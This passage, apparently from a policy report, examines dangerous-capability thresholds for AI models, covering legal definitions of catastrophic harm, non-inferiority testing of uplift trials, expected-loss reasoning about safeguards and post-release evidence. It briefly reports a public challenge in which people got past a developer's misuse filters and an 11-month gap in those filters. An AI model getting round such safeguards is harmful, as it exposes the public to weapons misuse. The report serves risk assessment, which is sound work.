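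A model at the Critical level in cyber security could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. These definitions can't saturate as a benchmark does, and they keep attention on the capabilities that matter, but no single score can settle whether a model meets them. For instance, completing every simulated attack on an undefended network doesn't show that a model can defeat a well-defended one.

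In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level in cyber security. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began a limited release. Only a small group of testers got Astra's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. For both companies, reaching a threshold determined what safeguards a model needed but did not by itself prevent a release. The remaining risk depends on how well those safeguards work, which testing the model without them can't measure.

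### Severe harm in law

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic harm by casualties and dollars. The law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

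The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Later amendments brought the act, which takes effect in January 2027, closer to California's law. The European Union's code of practice, which sets no number of deaths, asks developers to define their own tiers of risk, mainly in terms of model capabilities, and to justify why they consider the risk acceptable.

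The word "catastrophic" therefore covers very different amounts of harm.

| Document | Harm it describes |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | An event comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |

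Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. A model could therefore stay below CB-2 and still pose a catastrophic risk under California law.

California's law specifies the size of the harm but not a probability, so developers cannot compare a test result with it directly. The developer in the fictional example at the start of the report assumed two serious attempts a year, 6 extra completions per 100 attempts, and a 1% chance that a completed task leads to a successful attack. Release would then add a 0.12% chance per year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. That death toll is far above the law's threshold of 50, but the law doesn't define whether a 0.12% chance is "material".

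Suppose a regulator tolerated an added chance of at most 0.04% a year. The limit on uplift would be 0.0004 / (2 × 0.01) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and the developer's 6 points would be three times the limit. But if only 0.1% of completed tasks led to a successful attack, the limit would be 20 points and the same AI model would pass. Converting a legal limit on deaths into a limit on test results requires a risk model, and the resulting limit carries all of that risk model's uncertainty.

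### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of safety

Once a developer has a limit, it needs a test that can show a model is below it. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the model has no effect. A small trial can easily fail to contradict that assumption, even if the model helps people a great deal.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, some of whom used Claude while the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but rightly said that this was not strong evidence either way. If each group had four people, a statistically significant difference in completion rates in Claude's favor would have required everyone with Claude to succeed and everyone without it to fail. But all participants did surprisingly well on the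 basic tasks, which left Claude little room to help.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual starting assumption of no effect. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and assume the effect is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. A full equivalence test checks that the effect is neither too positive nor too negative, but a safety decision usually needs only the upper side, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. The model passes if the 95% upper limit on its uplift is below the margin. None of the four results below is statistically significant, but with a margin of 10 points, only two of them rule out an uplift of 10 points or more.

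| Trial | Finishers with and without the model | Uplift difference | Upper limit | Below 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional, 10 people per group | 1 and 1 | 0 points | 26 points | No |
| Fictional, 100 people per group | 6 and 6 | 0 points | 6 points | Yes |
| Fictional, 100 people per group | 12 and 6 | 6 points | 13 points | No |
| Active Site, 77 and 76 people | 4 and 5 | −1.4 points | 5 points | Yes |

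The limits are one-sided, so they are lower than the upper ends of the usual two-sided 95% intervals. The Active Site result applies only to the models, novices and tasks in that trial. It would narrowly fail if the margin were 5 points.

An equivalence test also gives a developer a reason to recruit more people, because a small trial will almost certainly fail it. With an ordinary test, a developer that wants a reassuring result benefits from running a small trial.

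The disadvantage is that narrow margins require large trials. If the completion rate is p in both groups and the margin is m, a trial with an 80% chance of passing a harmless model needs about 6.2 × 2p(1 − p) / m² people per group. With p at 6% and the 2-point margin from the regulator's example, that is about 1,740 people per group. No uplift trial so far has come close to that size. Developers that can't run such trials have to accept a wider margin, rely on other evidence or add safeguards without first establishing whether the uplift is within the margin.

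### Weighing delay against release

An expected-loss calculation can help with that choice. In this fictional example, a developer expects to offer a model for 12 months and estimates that it would bring society benefits worth $100 million a month. The developer also estimates a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If released without safeguards, a dangerous model would add expected harm of $600 million a month, counting deaths at an agreed money value, and a harmless one would add none. Safeguards cost $5 million a month in computing and wrongly blocked requests. A three-month trial would show for certain whether the model is dangerous.

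If safeguards stop 90% of the harm, releasing with them brings benefits of 12 × $95 million = $1,140 million. Expected harm is 12 × 20% × $60 million = $144 million, which leaves a net benefit of $996 million. The table gives this and three other options in millions of dollars.

| Option | Safeguards stop 90% | Safeguards stop 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | −240 | −240 |
| Release with safeguards and run no trial | 996 | 420 |
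| Delay for the trial, then decide | 783 | 720 |
| Release with safeguards, run the trial, then decide | 1,032 | 825 |

After a trial, the developer drops the safeguards if the model is harmless. If the model is dangerous, the developer keeps offering it with safeguards where the benefits exceed the remaining harm, and otherwise withdraws it.

A guarded release without a trial is better than delay if safeguards stop 90% of the harm but worse if they stop 50%, and the two are equal at about 71%. The developer's uncertainty about its safeguards therefore matters as much to this choice as its uncertainty about the model. Running the trial after a guarded release is better than delay in both cases, but only because the developer can withdraw the model after a bad result. It would not have this option if it had published the model for anyone to download.

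The calculation also shows how sure a developer must be before it does without safeguards. They are worth adding if

probability that the model is dangerous × harm if it is × share of harm they stop > cost of the safeguards.

With the 90% figure, safeguards are worthwhile if the probability exceeds 5 / (600 × 0.9), or about 0.9%. Even evidence that lowered the probability from 20% to 2% would not change the decision. If safeguards cost $60 million a month instead, the cut-off would be about 11%, and the same evidence would justify removing them. More evidence is worth gathering only if some plausible result would change what the developer does. This supports adding cheap safeguards whenever a model is close to a threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

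Safeguards also block legitimate work, however. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. The protection lost could be small if nearly all the removed blocks had stopped legitimate scientists, so the 85% figure doesn't show how much risk rose. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests the old filters caught that the new ones miss.

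The share of harm that safeguards stop is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get past an early version of the company's filters on eight questions. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. About 99% of these people failed to finish, but the filters could stop a smaller share of the harm, because one person who found a reliable method could publish it for others to use immediately. The challenge also concerned chemical weapons, and the released product used smaller filters, tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

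In the same report, Anthropic concludes that nobody can currently confidently quantify the expected catastrophic damages from this kind of misuse. It therefore aims to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, without setting a numerical target. This uncertainty is a fair reason to distrust the totals in a calculation like the one above, but a rough calculation can still show which assumption determines the answer and whether the choice stays the same across every plausible value.

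Finally, the result depends on whose losses count. If the developer in the example received all the benefits but bore only 1% of the harm, release without safeguards would be worth $1,186 million to it, compared with $1,139 million for a guarded release. It would therefore choose to release without safeguards, which costs society $240 million. This is a strong reason for outsiders to check the calculation, or for the law to make developers bear more of the harm.

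### Evidence that arrives after release

Safety evidence often arrives too late to inform a release decision, because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial takes months. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and testing several models in each. Developers would use benchmarks for the releases in between, and use the trial results to judge how far to trust those benchmarks.

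Righetti limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a model's safeguards are too weak, a developer that still runs the model on its own computers can tighten them. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. The schedule would not work for downloadable models or where too much harm could occur before the next trial. Righetti also wants developers to build and refine safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

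New evidence can be about the safeguards as well as the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic discovered an 11-month gap in its protections and downgraded a verdict from its February risk report. The 133 million chats are a measure of exposure rather than harm, but the gap means that the earlier estimate of remaining risk relied on a safeguard that did not cover all use.

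Monitoring can also show how people use a model. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. No trial with volunteers can provide this kind of evidence about who might misuse a model. It also supports the objection that trials of novices leave out an important group. But the number of blocked users, like any incident count, depends on how much the monitoring detects.

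Developers should therefore decide in advance which later findings would reopen a release decision. These could include an uplift difference above the margin, a published way around the filters, or a discovery that the filters were off. Each finding needs a planned response and a deadline, because a developer has more to lose from withdrawing a model that customers already pay for than from delaying its release.

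### Should thresholds be numerical?

The main argument for numerical thresholds is accountability. A developer that commits to a limit before testing can't easily raise it after a disappointing result, and outsiders can see whether the developer kept to it. Numerical thresholds also help keep decisions consistent, because the same result should lead to the same decision for a commercially important model as for a minor one.

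Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new version's basic design principle is flexibility. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The reply fairly corrects anyone who thought the promises were unbreakable, but it also concedes that they were weaker than many people had believed, which would be true of numerical promises too.

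The main argument against numerical thresholds is that they can look more exact than the evidence behind them. Anthropic has published nothing that shows why 2.8 is acceptable and 3.0 is not, and a trial with nine people per group is too small to distinguish the two. A numerical threshold also gives developers a reason to design tests that keep the result below the limit without making the model safer.

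Secrecy also weakens the case for numbers. Anthropic keeps some of its limits and results for dangerous capabilities private because it considers them sensitive. The company can still hold its own staff to a secret limit, but the public can't hold anyone to it. Showing the limits and results to independent reviewers before release would solve much of this. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

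Overall judgement avoids false precision and can include evidence that no single test captures. But it makes motivated reasoning easier, because a developer can give more weight to whichever evidence favours release. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a strong argument, and would prefer third parties to decide. Until they do, numbers are probably most useful as triggers for caution. A developer could promise to add safeguards whenever a model crosses a limit, while remaining free to add them below it. The Opus 4 decision fits that rule, since Anthropic used judgement to override the number only in the cautious direction.

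Developers could extend this idea by keeping the main thresholds and adding warning levels that would be reached earlier. These would be based on things they can measure, such as how quickly novices finish a difficult step or how often an expert has to correct the model. Each level would have a response fixed in advance, such as a larger trial or a new filter. A partial result would then be a reason to act, and the developer would have to justify doing nothing.

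In the Active Site trial, completion rates gave no reason for alarm, but people with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. A warning level based on time could have prompted further work on the steps where models helped. However, early triggers might often go off for models that speed up easy steps but leave the hardest step as hard as before. Developers could reduce these false alarms by setting triggers only for steps that stop many people from finishing, such as molecular cloning in that trial. They would have to review the list of steps regularly, because once models make one step easy, a different step becomes the main obstacle.
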